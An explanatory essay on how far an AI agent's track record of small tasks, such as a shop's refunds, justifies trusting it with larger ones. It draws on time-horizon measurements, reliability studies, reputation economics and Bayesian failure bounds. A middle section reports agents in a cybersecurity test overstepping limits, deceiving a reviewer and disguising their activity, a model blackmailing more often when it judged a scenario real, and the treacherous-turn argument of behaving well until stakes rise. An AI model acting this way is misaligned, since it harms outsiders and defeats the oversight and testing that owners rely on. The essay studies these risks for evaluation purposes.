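Here h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls around that point. The 80% horizon, the length at which the same curve passes through 80%, is h divided by 4^(1/β). Both horizons are measured in human working time. An agent typically finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for 12 hours.

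The March 2026 note gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and its table of corrections implies an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. In May, METR updated *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its estimates. It added an estimate of at least 16 hours at 50% for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

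The suite has few long tasks and none over 30 hours, so the longest horizons depend on a handful of results. When METR leaves out the tasks whose contents are public, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon falls from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. How long the tasks take humans is also uncertain. About one in five of METR's estimated times is probably wrong by more than a factor of four, and the longest estimates are likely to be too high. One correction for this noise, which METR calls very uncertain, would put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 7 hours 38 minutes and its 80% horizon at 1 hour 16 minutes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that plausible errors in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would hardly change how fast horizons grow.

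In November 2026, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgment. Models designed tests for METR's staff, who judged none of the tests useful.

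Ordinary work is also messier than the tasks in METR's main suite, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that OpenAI's internal figures show much shorter 80% horizons on real research work than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He compares the figures with those extrapolations, not directly with METR's measurements, but his argument is still a reason not to apply a horizon from tidy programming tasks to a shop's paperwork.

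The year of accounts might not count as a long task in METR's sense. METR regards a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its long tasks are ones that people can't easily split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. Matching payments is mostly many short tasks, so even a very long time horizon isn't enough to establish that the agent can get 300 days right without a mistake, and its accuracy per day matters more. Tracing an unexplained difference through a year of records is closer to what METR measures.

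### Ord's constant failure rate

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple link between METR's horizons and the accumulation of errors. On his model, for each minute a task would take a human, an agent has the same chance of failing, however much of the task it has already done. This is the same idea as pⁿ, but it doesn't require counting steps or dividing the task into equal parts.

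The agent's success then declines like a radioactive substance, and its 50% horizon h is its half-life:

chance of success = 2^(−t / h)

Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The formula also gives the horizon for any other success rate. For 80% it is

ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32

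times the 50% horizon, and for 99% it is about one seventieth. When Ord wrote, the best model in METR's data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. The model predicts 19 minutes at 80%, which is close, given how noisy the measurements are.

Claude Opus 4.5 fits a constant failure rate much less well. Its 50% horizon on METR's original suite was 4 hours 49 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes at a constant rate, but METR measured 27 minutes. (When METR (2026) moved to a larger suite, its 50% estimate for Opus 4.5 rose by 11%.) Opus 4.6 has a similar gap. Its 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, while a constant rate predicts almost four hours.

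Some of the gap comes from the measurement. Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's statistical method made its curves too shallow, which lowered 80% horizons in general and raised the 50% horizons of strong models. The curve's shape still distorts the estimates, because a steep curve can't fit models' occasional failures on very easy tasks. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical results were strictly better than the real ones. Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans also flattens the curve. After METR's correction for this, the 50% horizon is still about six times the 80% horizon, compared with about three times under a constant failure rate.

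The shop owner would want a success rate nearer 99% than 80% before letting the agent work unchecked, but METR's data can't determine the 99% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds 99% of the time. For Opus 4.5, a constant failure rate would put it at about four minutes, while the type of curve METR uses, drawn through the two measured points, would put it at about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short.

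### Tasks of equal length

Differences between tasks can produce a wide gap between the 80% and 50% horizons even if every task follows Ord's rule. Suppose that, at every length, an agent always succeeds on half the tasks and has a half-life of 37 minutes on the other half. At 27 minutes, it succeeds on 60% of the second half, or 80% of all tasks. At 4 hours 49 minutes, it succeeds on almost none of the second half, or about 50% of all tasks. These lengths match METR's two horizons for Opus 4.5. The example shows that a model may fail many short tasks because they are of a kind it does badly, rather than at random. It is too simple, though, because the agent's success rate would never fall below 50% on longer tasks.

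Tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty for AI. When METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) also finds that the time a task takes people is an uneven guide to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely increases with length between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises steadily for longer tasks.

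*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* drops the chain of steps and treats a task's length as a rating of its difficulty, like a chess player's rating. Taken literally, this makes the odds of success h to t, where h is the agent's 50% horizon and t is the task's length, so an agent reaches 80% on tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. That ratio matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results almost exactly, but for Opus 4.5 it predicts an 80% horizon of 72 minutes, still far more than the measured 27.

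Gus Hamilton (2026) explained the results differently. He fitted a curve that allows the risk of failure to change during a task, and for every model the fitted risk fell as the task went on. It fell faster for people, which he took as a sign that they are better at correcting errors. Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew the idea of a constant rate, although he remained puzzled by Opus 4.5. He had already noted in a footnote to his original paper that a mixture of easier and harder tasks would make the risk appear to fall even if it were constant within each task.

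The two explanations have different implications for retrying a failed task. If the agent is merely more likely to fail early in every task, the failure was bad luck, and a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first. If some tasks are harder for the agent than others, the failure suggests that this is one of the harder ones, so a second attempt will probably fail too.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves of success against length can't show that an agent's risk of failure falls during a task, but argues that repeated attempts can help settle the question. If the risk is constant within each task and the mix of tasks is the same at every length, passing four attempts at a one-hour task is as hard as passing one attempt at a four-hour task. The length at which an agent has an even chance of passing all four attempts would then be four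 times shorter than its 50% horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which that length was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, because attempts at the same task so often had the same result.

Under Zhao's assumptions, this suggests that the risk rises during a task, or that longer tasks get harder for AI faster than human time increases. His own estimates suggest the same for the five strongest models in METR's original data. In the newer data, the result depends on whether METR timed people or estimated how long they would take. Zhao acknowledges that the data can't verify his assumptions, so whether the risk rises during a task is still unsettled. The evidence that tasks differ is firmer because it comes directly from repeated attempts.

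### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent's failures are spread over all its tasks or concentrated in a few. For example, two agents could both succeed in 90% of attempts, one because it has a 90% chance on every task and the other because it always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth.

| | Average success | At least one success in five attempts | Five successes in five attempts |
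|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every task | 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| Always right on nine tasks in ten | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Researchers call the measure in the third column pass@k and the one in the fourth pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. Pass@k is relevant when someone can recognize a good result and discard the others, as a programmer can with code that has to pass a test. Pass^k is the better guide when the agent pays out money, because the first attempt counts.

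*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* applies this distinction to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers ran each model five times on every task in two sets. One has 165 research tasks that require browsing the web and handling files. The other has 26 customer-service cases in which the agent changes bookings, processes cancellations and issues refunds, so it is unusually close to the shop's work.

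They measured consistency partly by whether repeated attempts had the same outcome. If q is the share of successful attempts at a task, the score is

(2q − 1)²

averaged over all tasks. Five successes out of five give a score of 1, and four out of five give 0.36. Other measures of consistency compare the actions the agent took and the resources it used. To measure robustness, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data or made tools fail, then divided the agent's success rate by its normal one. For predictability, they asked the agent after each task how confident it was and compared its answers with the results.

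Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only a little, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the research tasks. Even the newest models still produced inconsistent outcomes, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled failing tools well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request. The newer models' confidence was closer to their actual success rate, but on the research tasks they were no better than older models at telling their successes from their failures. On the customer-service tasks, wrong charges and refunds were every model's most common rule violation.

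The consistency score can fall when an agent becomes more useful to its owner. An agent that always fails gets a perfect 1, so if a new version succeeds half the time on tasks that the old version never solved, its consistency on them drops from 1 to 0. Part of the difference between progress in capability and progress in reliability may therefore come from how consistency is scored. An agent whose success rate on every task rises from 80% to 95% also becomes much more dependable, since its chance of five successes in a row rises from 33% to 77%. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were doubling about as fast as 50% horizons, which suggests that dependable performance was then keeping pace. In the study that used the consistency score, the evidence that current agents remain inconsistent is stronger than the comparison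 of the two rates of progress, though the study covers only two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each.

### What one success is worth

In METR's results for GPT-5, the agent always succeeds at a third of the tasks that take a person about two hours and always fails at another third. For a rough calculation, suppose it succeeds half the time at the remaining third. Its first attempt at one of these tasks then has a 50% chance of success. If it succeeds, the task can't be one it always fails, and is twice as likely to be one it always completes as one it completes half the time. A second attempt at the same task therefore has an 83% chance of success, and the chance that the ten attempts after the first all succeed is about 67%. If every task instead had a 50% chance of success on each attempt, a first success would leave the chance for the second at 50%, and the next ten would all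 succeed about once in a thousand times.

A single success is thus considerable evidence that an agent will succeed again at exactly the same task, but weaker evidence once the wording, documents or tools change, as the tests with reworded requests show. Real work seldom repeats exactly, and next year's accounts will contain different payments, new suppliers and perhaps a new kind of fee.

One correct year of accounts is mainly evidence of the agent's accuracy per day. An owner who thinks daily accuracies of 99.5% and 99.9% are equally likely should give the agent a 48% chance of a correct year. After that year, the chance that the next one will be correct rises to 62% if the agent got every day right and falls to 35% if it didn't. Neither result is conclusive, and the owner has to check the whole year to learn it.

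The owner can learn more by giving the agent a past year that an accountant has already reconciled and having it do the work five times from scratch. Wherever two attempts differ, at least one is wrong, so the differences show which kinds of payment give the agent trouble. The owner should also check the entries that match in all five attempts against the accountant's version, because the agent may have made the same mistake every time, such as booking the courier's rebate as sales income.

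## Whether an agent behaves the same when more is at stake

If the agent reconciled last year's accounts correctly five times, the owner would have good evidence that it can do the work. Premise 4, that the agent behaves the same when more is at stake, is about conduct rather than skill, since an accurate bookkeeper may still steal.

An agent can behave differently when more is at stake, for three reasons. More valuable work usually requires wider access, which lets the agent do things it couldn't do in routine tasks. The agent may also change its behavior when it sees signs that someone is testing it, or that the situation is real. Or it may have aims of its own, and behave well only while it has little to gain by behaving badly.

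### Actions the record never allowed

The agent can pay a refund or decline it. Negotiating the supplier contract would require an email account, the shop's sales figures and perhaps authority to accept terms. The agent could then send the figures to the wrong person, promise an order the shop can't afford, or invent a rival quote to get a lower price. The record contains no case where the agent could have done any of these things but didn't.

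The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, encountered this problem in its own work in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges in simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went outside the test's limits and targeted real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived the reviewer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

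Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so these figures are a poor estimate of how often such behavior occurs. But without internet access, the same agents could not have reached anyone outside, and their record would have shown no such actions.

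AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider it soon enough as models became more capable. It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. The shop owner would be making a similar assumption by giving the agent access to the email account because it had handled refunds well.

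According to AISI, the agents did all this to complete the task. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, and AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so this can't be the whole explanation. The shop's agent never faced this kind of pressure when handling refunds, because declining one was always acceptable. If the owner told it to get 10% off a supplier's price and the supplier refused, inventing a quote might be the only way to succeed.

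### Signs of a test

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) measured how a model's conduct varies with its view of the situation. In one scenario, a model with access to a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it said it was being tested.

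Suppose an agent with these two rates thinks 90% of trial cases are tests, but only 10% of live cases. It would misbehave in about 11% of the trial cases and 50% of the live ones, even though the agent is the same.

That calculation assumes that the model's view of the situation caused the difference in conduct. The experiment can't establish this, because the researchers did not assign the views at random. An existing inclination to blackmail might lead a model to treat the situation as real, and what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its behavior.

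Thinking that a situation is a test could also make an agent behave worse. An agent that believes the people it writes to are characters in an exercise may see no harm in deceiving them. AISI could not be certain when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world, or how far they believed the scenario was fictional, and its analysis so far has mixed results. The incident is more worrying if the agents knew the outsiders were real, because agents that thought the outsiders were part of the exercise might have behaved better in ordinary use.

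For the owner, the problem arises mainly with trials. The refunds were real work, and the agent had little reason to think otherwise. Replaying an old negotiation or a past year of accounts is a good way to measure skill, but the agent could infer from old dates and a supplier who never replies that nothing is at risk. Such a trial is therefore weaker evidence of the agent's restraint than of its accuracy.

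### Sobel's adviser

An agent with its own aims raises a problem that economists have long studied. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain and can be judged only by their actions. The other party may be a friend, with the same interests, or an enemy, with opposed ones. Restating the theory in *Reputation Pays*, Salonen and Wiberg (1987) write that an enemy has an incentive to behave like a friend until it exploits the trust it has gained.

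A simplified version with two decisions shows why. Suppose an adviser tells the shop owner which of two lots of stock to buy, first for a small purchase and later for a large one. The owner gains the amount at stake by following true advice, loses it by following false advice, and gains nothing by ignoring the adviser. The adviser is either a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who gains whatever the owner loses and loses whatever the owner gains. The owner thinks there is a 60% chance that the adviser is a friend, and follows advice that is more likely to be true than false.

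An enemy lies on the last decision because no later decision depends on their reputation. They may also lie on the first, but that would expose them and end the owner's trust.

| Small stake, then large stake | Enemy lies at once | Enemy tells the truth first, then lies |
|---|---|---|
| $100, then $150 | $100 | −$100 + $150 = $50 |
| $100, then $10,000 | $100 | −$100 + $10,000 = $9,900 |

In this example, the enemy waits whenever the large stake is more than twice the small one. With stakes of $100 and $150, the enemy lies at once, so a true answer proves that the adviser is a friend. With stakes of $100 and $10,000, both friend and enemy tell the truth about the small purchase. The owner's belief that the adviser is a friend therefore stays at 60%, and the owner has a 40% chance of losing $10,000.

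*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) distinguishes two benefits of watching an adviser's early conduct, discipline and sorting. Discipline means that an adviser with bad motives gives better advice while they have a reputation to protect. Sorting means that the decision maker finds out what kind of adviser they have. With the $10,000 purchase ahead, the owner gets discipline on the small purchase but no sorting, because a badly motivated agent behaves like a good one. With only the $150 purchase ahead, such an agent has too little reason to behave well, so the small purchase reveals its motives. A spotless record may therefore mean only that the agent was protecting its reputation.

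A more suspicious owner learns a little from the small purchase. Say the owner starts out 40% sure that the adviser is a friend. If every enemy told the truth about the small purchase, the owner would still be 40% sure and would ignore the advice on the large one, so the enemy would have given up money for nothing. If every enemy lied, a true answer would prove friendship, so an enemy could profit by giving one. The two sides reach a balance when an enemy tells the truth two times in three. A true answer then raises the owner's belief from 40% to 50%, and the owner follows the advice on the $10,000 purchase only 2% of the time. At that rate, the enemy expects to gain as much by waiting as by lying at once.

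An enemy may also lie early if they doubt that the large decision will ever come, but the doubt has to be strong when the stakes differ this much. Against the owner with the 60% belief, even a 3% chance of being asked about the $10,000 purchase makes waiting worth $200 on average, compared with $100 for lying immediately.

Later models of reputation usually follow the same pattern of building trust and then exploiting it, according to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who apply the idea to sources of secret intelligence. Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, had already asked when a government should use a double agent or a code it has broken, and when it should save that resource for something more important, since using it may reveal it. He concluded that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting their opponents when the stakes become large.

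### Starting small

If a large jump in stakes makes an enemy wait, smaller steps might lead them to act sooner. In the example above, suppose the purchases rise by half each time, from $100 to $150 to $225. An enemy who lies at once gains $100. One who waits for the second purchase gains $50, and one who waits for the third loses $25 overall. The enemy therefore lies at once, and the owner loses $100 before finding out.

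Watson (2002), in *Starting Small and Commitment*, studied a more general version in which two partners, each unsure of the other, jointly set the stakes and decide over time whether to cooperate or betray. In the most efficient equilibria, the stakes generally start small and grow, and the partners' behavior quickly distinguishes good partners from bad ones. Two good partners can end up cooperating however pessimistic they were at the start. A grant summary on Grantome gives the example of arms treaties, which countries usually agree in phases so that a country inclined to cheat is tempted to do so while little is at stake.

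Quick separation depends on both sides keeping to a suitable schedule. Watson contrasts it with the outcome in his earlier paper, *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999), which requires that the partners not want to revise the plan together later. Nothing binds the shop owner to a schedule, and after 200 good refunds they may want to skip several steps.

Starting small can also serve to delay the exposure of a biased party. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models an honest adviser whose client may secretly be biased. Here, too, the stakes rise when the possible bias is large, but the way they rise encourages a biased client to act like an unbiased one for much of the relationship. Neither side wants early exposure, because it would end the flow of information. The greater the conflict of interest, the smaller the early stakes and the faster they grow,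 so they can stay very small for a long time and then climb steeply near the end. An owner who moved an agent from 200 small refunds straight to a supplier contract would be following much the same path, and the refunds would not have screened out a bad agent.

The stock example also assumes that honesty costs the enemy money. An AI agent with hidden aims would probably lose nothing by paying a $40 refund correctly. It could then gain by waiting for any larger opportunity that is likely enough to come, so even small increases in the stakes may not lead it to reveal its aims. Raising the stakes slowly limits what the owner can lose at each step, but it separates good agents from bad ones only if the bad ones lose something by waiting.

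### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) applies similar reasoning to AI. He describes a system that cooperates while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong enough, a change he calls the treacherous turn. The argument depends on several premises, and some are more plausible than others for an agent in a shop.

The argument begins with a system whose aims differ from those of the people in charge. Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. If he is right, such a system is possible, but that doesn't mean a particular agent is one.

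The system must also understand that people would stop or change it if it revealed its aims, and it must be able to hide them. Current agents show some of this ability. When someone publicly challenged the most active agent in AISI's tests, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. But it was hiding its methods to complete a task people had set, so this is evidence that an agent may try to deceive people, and much weaker evidence that an agent has long-term aims of its own.

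Next, good conduct has to serve the system's aims while it is weak. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, explains that a weak system gets more by cooperating and trading with others than by taking what it wants. Waiting for a big enough opportunity doesn't require memory. Even if the refund agent starts afresh with each customer, the same underlying model could judge each opportunity as it arises.

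Finally, the argument requires that the system at some point gains more by acting on its own aims. Bostrom has in mind a system so powerful that human opposition no longer matters, and negotiating a contract won't give the shop's agent that kind of power. Sobel's adviser needs only a bigger opportunity than the present one, but it is hard to say what an agent would want from a small shop's supplier. This is the weakest part of the argument in the shop owner's case, but it is stronger for a company that gives an agent control over its security systems or the training of other AI models.

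Bostrom also describes a version without any early deception. A system told to make its sponsor happy starts by giving useful answers, its only means at first, and later finds that it could put electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Similarly, the shop might tell an agent to keep complaints low. While the agent can only handle refunds, it has to treat customers well, but with access to the complaints file it could delete the complaints. In both cases the aim stays the same, and only the system's access or ability changes.

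### How much good conduct can prove

Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, worries that Bostrom's treacherous turn argument proves too much. Sceptical theists answer the problem of evil by saying that apparently pointless suffering may have a purpose beyond human understanding, so we can't infer that it is pointless. Danaher thinks Bostrom rejects the inference from apparently safe behavior to actual safety in much the same way. He asks whether any amount of testing could then count as evidence of safety, and suspects that Bostrom intends a very strong form of this doubt.

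By Bayes' rule, good conduct on small refunds is evidence that an agent has no bad aims, but only up to a limit. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 98% chance that the agent has no bad aims, a 1% chance that it has bad aims and would show them even on small refunds, and a 1% chance that it has bad aims and would wait until more is at stake. A long clean record practically rules out the second possibility. This raises the chance that the agent has no bad aims from 98% to 98/99, or about 99%, and further refunds leave it there. The limit depends on how likely the owner thought the third possibility was at the start. People who disagree about the treacherous turn mostly disagree about that starting probability, and the refund record can't settle it.

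Testing an agent in varied situations can reveal more than repeating the same test, because an agent that waits for the right moment to misbehave has to recognize that moment. Suppose such an agent would give itself away in 5% of situations that differ in stakes, privacy and apparent realism. It would get through 50 of them without doing so only about 8% of the time. Fifty clean results would then cut the remaining chance that the agent is of this kind from about 1% to less than 0.1%. The calculation fails if the agent recognizes all 50 situations as tests, but it shows why consistent behavior across different situations is some evidence of a stable disposition.

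Most agent failures can also be explained without hidden aims. A refund agent, for example, may misread a date or follow an instruction too literally. AISI attributes even its most alarming case to an agent persistently pursuing its assigned goal. This should reassure an owner who fears betrayal, but giving an agent access to an email account is still risky, because an agent that deceives a supplier to meet a target can do as much damage as one with its own plans.

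The dramatic cases also come from unusual conditions. Anthropic built its blackmail scenario to leave the model few other options, and reported no evidence of such behavior in real deployments. AISI gave its agents a difficult hacking task with their safety filters off, and sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent tester disclosed incidents on the same day, but these too arose in cybersecurity evaluations. Such tests show that this conduct is possible, but don't measure how often it would happen in a shop.

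### Evidence beyond the record

Before giving an agent wider access, the owner can list everything the new permissions would allow, including things no one would ask for. This list is more useful evidence than the agent's past behavior, and the owner can use it to withhold any permissions the task doesn't need. If the agent can't send the sales figures to anyone, the owner doesn't have to predict whether it would. The owner can also state what is off limits and say that failing to get the discount is acceptable. That removes some of the pressure to break the rules when the agent believes, rightly or wrongly, that it can't succeed within them.

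A log of the agent's actions can reveal misconduct even when the outcome looks good. AISI discovered its incident because security staff noticed unusual network traffic, and it is now adding monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen. The agent's written reasoning may also help, though it may not include everything that influences the agent.

To find out whether signs of testing change the agent's behavior, the owner could give it the same case twice, once labeled as an exercise and once made to look like live work, with the payment and email connections secretly disabled. If the agent behaves differently, its behavior in trials is a poor guide to what it will do in live work. If it behaves the same way, it may be consistent, or it may have recognized that the second case was also a test.

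The owner can do little to find out whether an agent has hidden aims. Developers know how they trained the model and can examine its internal workings, and independent testers can put it in situations that no shop could safely create. These sources provide what Lee and See call information about process and purpose, which the refund record lacks. Incident reports from other customers are also evidence, because everyone using the same model relies on much the same dispositions.

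The $5,000 standard refund needs little of this. The agent would have the same two options as before, and the larger sum gives it no obvious reason to choose differently, though the owner can't rule out that it would. For the contract, the owner could set up a mock negotiation in which the supplier refuses any discount and no rival quote exists. The agent would fail by inventing a quote and earn some trust by truthfully reporting the refusal, though less if it could tell that the supplier wasn't real.

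## How many successes are enough for a given cost of failure

Premise 5 is that the agent's chance of success is high enough for the cost of failure. To test this premise alone, suppose premises 2 to 4 hold for the standard $5,000 refund, so that the small refunds count fully as evidence about it. The owner still has to work out how reliable the agent needs to be, and whether 200 clean refunds are enough evidence that the agent is that reliable.

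### The delegation threshold

Let p be the agent's chance of success, G what the owner gains from a success compared with doing the task by hand, and L what the owner loses from a failure. Delegation pays on average if

p × G > (1 − p) × L

or, rearranged, if

p > L / (L + G)

Failures must therefore be rarer than G / (L + G). (Vafa and colleagues' threshold for handing over a question is the same formula, with α equal to L / G.)

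Suppose a $5,000 refund costs $20 in labor to do by hand and a $50 refund costs $2, because the larger one needs more care. If the agent gets a refund wrong, the owner loses the full amount and saves no labor, because sorting out the mistake takes as long as doing the refund by hand. The agent then saves money on average only if it fails on fewer than 1 in 251 of the $5,000 refunds (20 / 5,020) or 1 in 26 of the $50 refunds (2 / 52).

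A harder task can require a lower success rate. If handling a $40 dispute would take $10 worth of the owner's time, delegating such disputes is worthwhile as long as the agent gets fewer than one in five wrong.

The formula also assumes that the owner never makes mistakes. If the owner gets one large refund in 500 wrong, doing one by hand costs another $10 on average, and the agent only has to fail less often than 30 / 5,020, or 1 time in 167. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes the same point about surgeons, who fail often enough that even a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk.

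### What 200 clean refunds prove

An agent that fails 1.5% of the time has about a 5% chance of handling 200 refunds without an error, and a worse agent has a smaller chance. So if an agent has handled 200 refunds without an error, statisticians call 1.5% the 95% upper bound on its failure rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a shortcut called the rule of three to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After n cases without one, the bound is about 3/n, provided n is above 30. The rule works because an event that occurs three times on average has about a 5% chance of not occurring at all.

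Bayes' rule gives a single expected failure rate instead of a bound. If the owner starts with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after n successes in n attempts the expected chance of success on the next one is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

For 200 refunds this is 201/202, so the expected failure rate is 1 in 202.

Both figures are above the threshold of 1 in 251 for the $5,000 refund. The upper bound is almost four times the threshold. The expected rate is only slightly above it, but at that rate the owner would still lose about $5 per refund on average. The table shows how many clean successes would be enough, if they come from tasks of the same kind.

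| Task | Gain | Loss | Failures must be rarer than | Clean successes needed, by expected rate | Clean successes needed, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard refund of $50 | $2 | $50 | 1 in 26 | 25 | 77 |
| Dispute over $40 | $10 | $40 | 1 in 5 | 4 | 14 |
| Standard refund of $5,000 | $20 | $5,000 | 1 in 251 | 250 | 751 |

### Two standards of proof

The owner is 50 refunds short by the expected-rate standard and 551 short by the 95% bound. The standards differ because the expected rate averages over all the failure rates the agent might have, while the 95% bound limits how often a bad agent can pass by luck.

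With a uniform prior, there is still a 37% chance after 250 clean refunds that the agent fails more often than once in 251. A risk-neutral owner, who cares only about the average result, can accept that because the agent may also fail much less often than that. But an agent that fails once in 100 refunds would cost the owner an average of about $30 per $5,000 refund. Such an agent has an 8% chance of handling 250 refunds without an error, and about one chance in 1,900 of handling 751. Requiring 751 clean refunds instead of 250 therefore gives more protection, but the owner has to keep doing large refunds by hand for longer.

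The expected rate suits an owner who risks their own money, makes many such decisions, and could absorb any single loss. A payment company approving one agent for thousands of shops has more reason to require 95% or 99% confidence, because its mistake would recur in every shop and other people would bear the losses. But 95% is not a special threshold. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report on testing driverless cars, notes that the automotive industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level, 174 clean refunds would be enough, and the shop's agent would already qualify.

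Using the upper bound as an estimate, out of caution, can lead to worse decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such bounds may backfire in further calculations, and recommends being "candid" rather than conservative. Suppose a long record shows that an employee gets one refund in 100 wrong. An owner who compares that 1% with the agent's upper bound of 1.5% will keep the employee on the job, although the agent's expected failure rate is half the employee's. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several bounds compounds the pessimism. If a task has three steps, each with 200 clean results, the three bounds add up to 4.5%. With a uniform prior for each step, the chance that the total failure rate exceeds 4.5% is about 0.6%, far below the intended 5%.

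The Bayesian figure also has a weakness, because it depends on the prior. A uniform prior is equivalent to having already seen one success and one failure. Another standard prior for someone with no information is equivalent to half a success and half a failure, and it gives an expected failure rate of 1 in 402 after 200 clean refunds. An owner using that prior would let the agent handle the $5,000 refund today, while one using the uniform prior would wait. When the choice of prior changes the decision, the owner should look for real prior information, such as how the same agent has done in other shops.

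### Which successes to count

The estimate of 1 in 202 treats all 200 refunds as one kind of task. But each refund belongs to many classes, such as disputed refunds, refunds for shoes, or refunds to customers abroad. The agent has a different record in each class, and the owner can't tell from the outcomes alone which class to use for the next case. This is the reference-class problem. A narrow class resembles the target task more closely but contains fewer cases.

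Taken alone, the 10 disputed refunds give an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate for disputes and an expected rate of 1 in 12. The expected rate would be low enough for a $40 dispute of the same sort, where the documents settle the matter, but far too high for a $5,000 one.

Dividing the record also changes the overall estimate. Suppose the owner estimates the two classes separately and expects the same mix as before, with 95% standard refunds and 5% disputes. The expected failure rate is then

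0.95 × 1/192 + 0.05 × 1/12 ≈ 1 in 110

which is nearly twice the pooled rate, from exactly the same 200 outcomes. The difference comes from giving each class its own uniform prior, which counts for much more in a class of 10 than in a class of 190.

*CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components that affect safety, keeps a separate failure estimate for each kind of situation. This makes sense when every situation has plenty of data, but a shop with only 10 disputes also has to use evidence from its other refunds. The owner could count each standard refund as a tenth of a dispute, though that fraction is a guess. That would give the equivalent of 29 clean disputes and an expected failure rate of 1 in 31. Littlewood and Strigini found the same difficulty when engineers judge a new product by the record of similar ones. The sample may be too small, and the new product may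 not belong to the population the sample came from. More cases reduce only the sampling error, and no one had a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

If the owner grouped refunds by size, the $5,000 refund would be alone in its group, since no refund in the record was above $50. The small refunds are evidence of how the agent would handle it only if premises 2 to 4 hold.

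### When the figures apply

These calculations assume that future tasks come from the same mix as past ones, that outcomes are independent, and that the system doesn't change. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) discuss these conditions for self-driving vehicles in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. They warn, for instance, against using a summer's driving to predict performance in winter.

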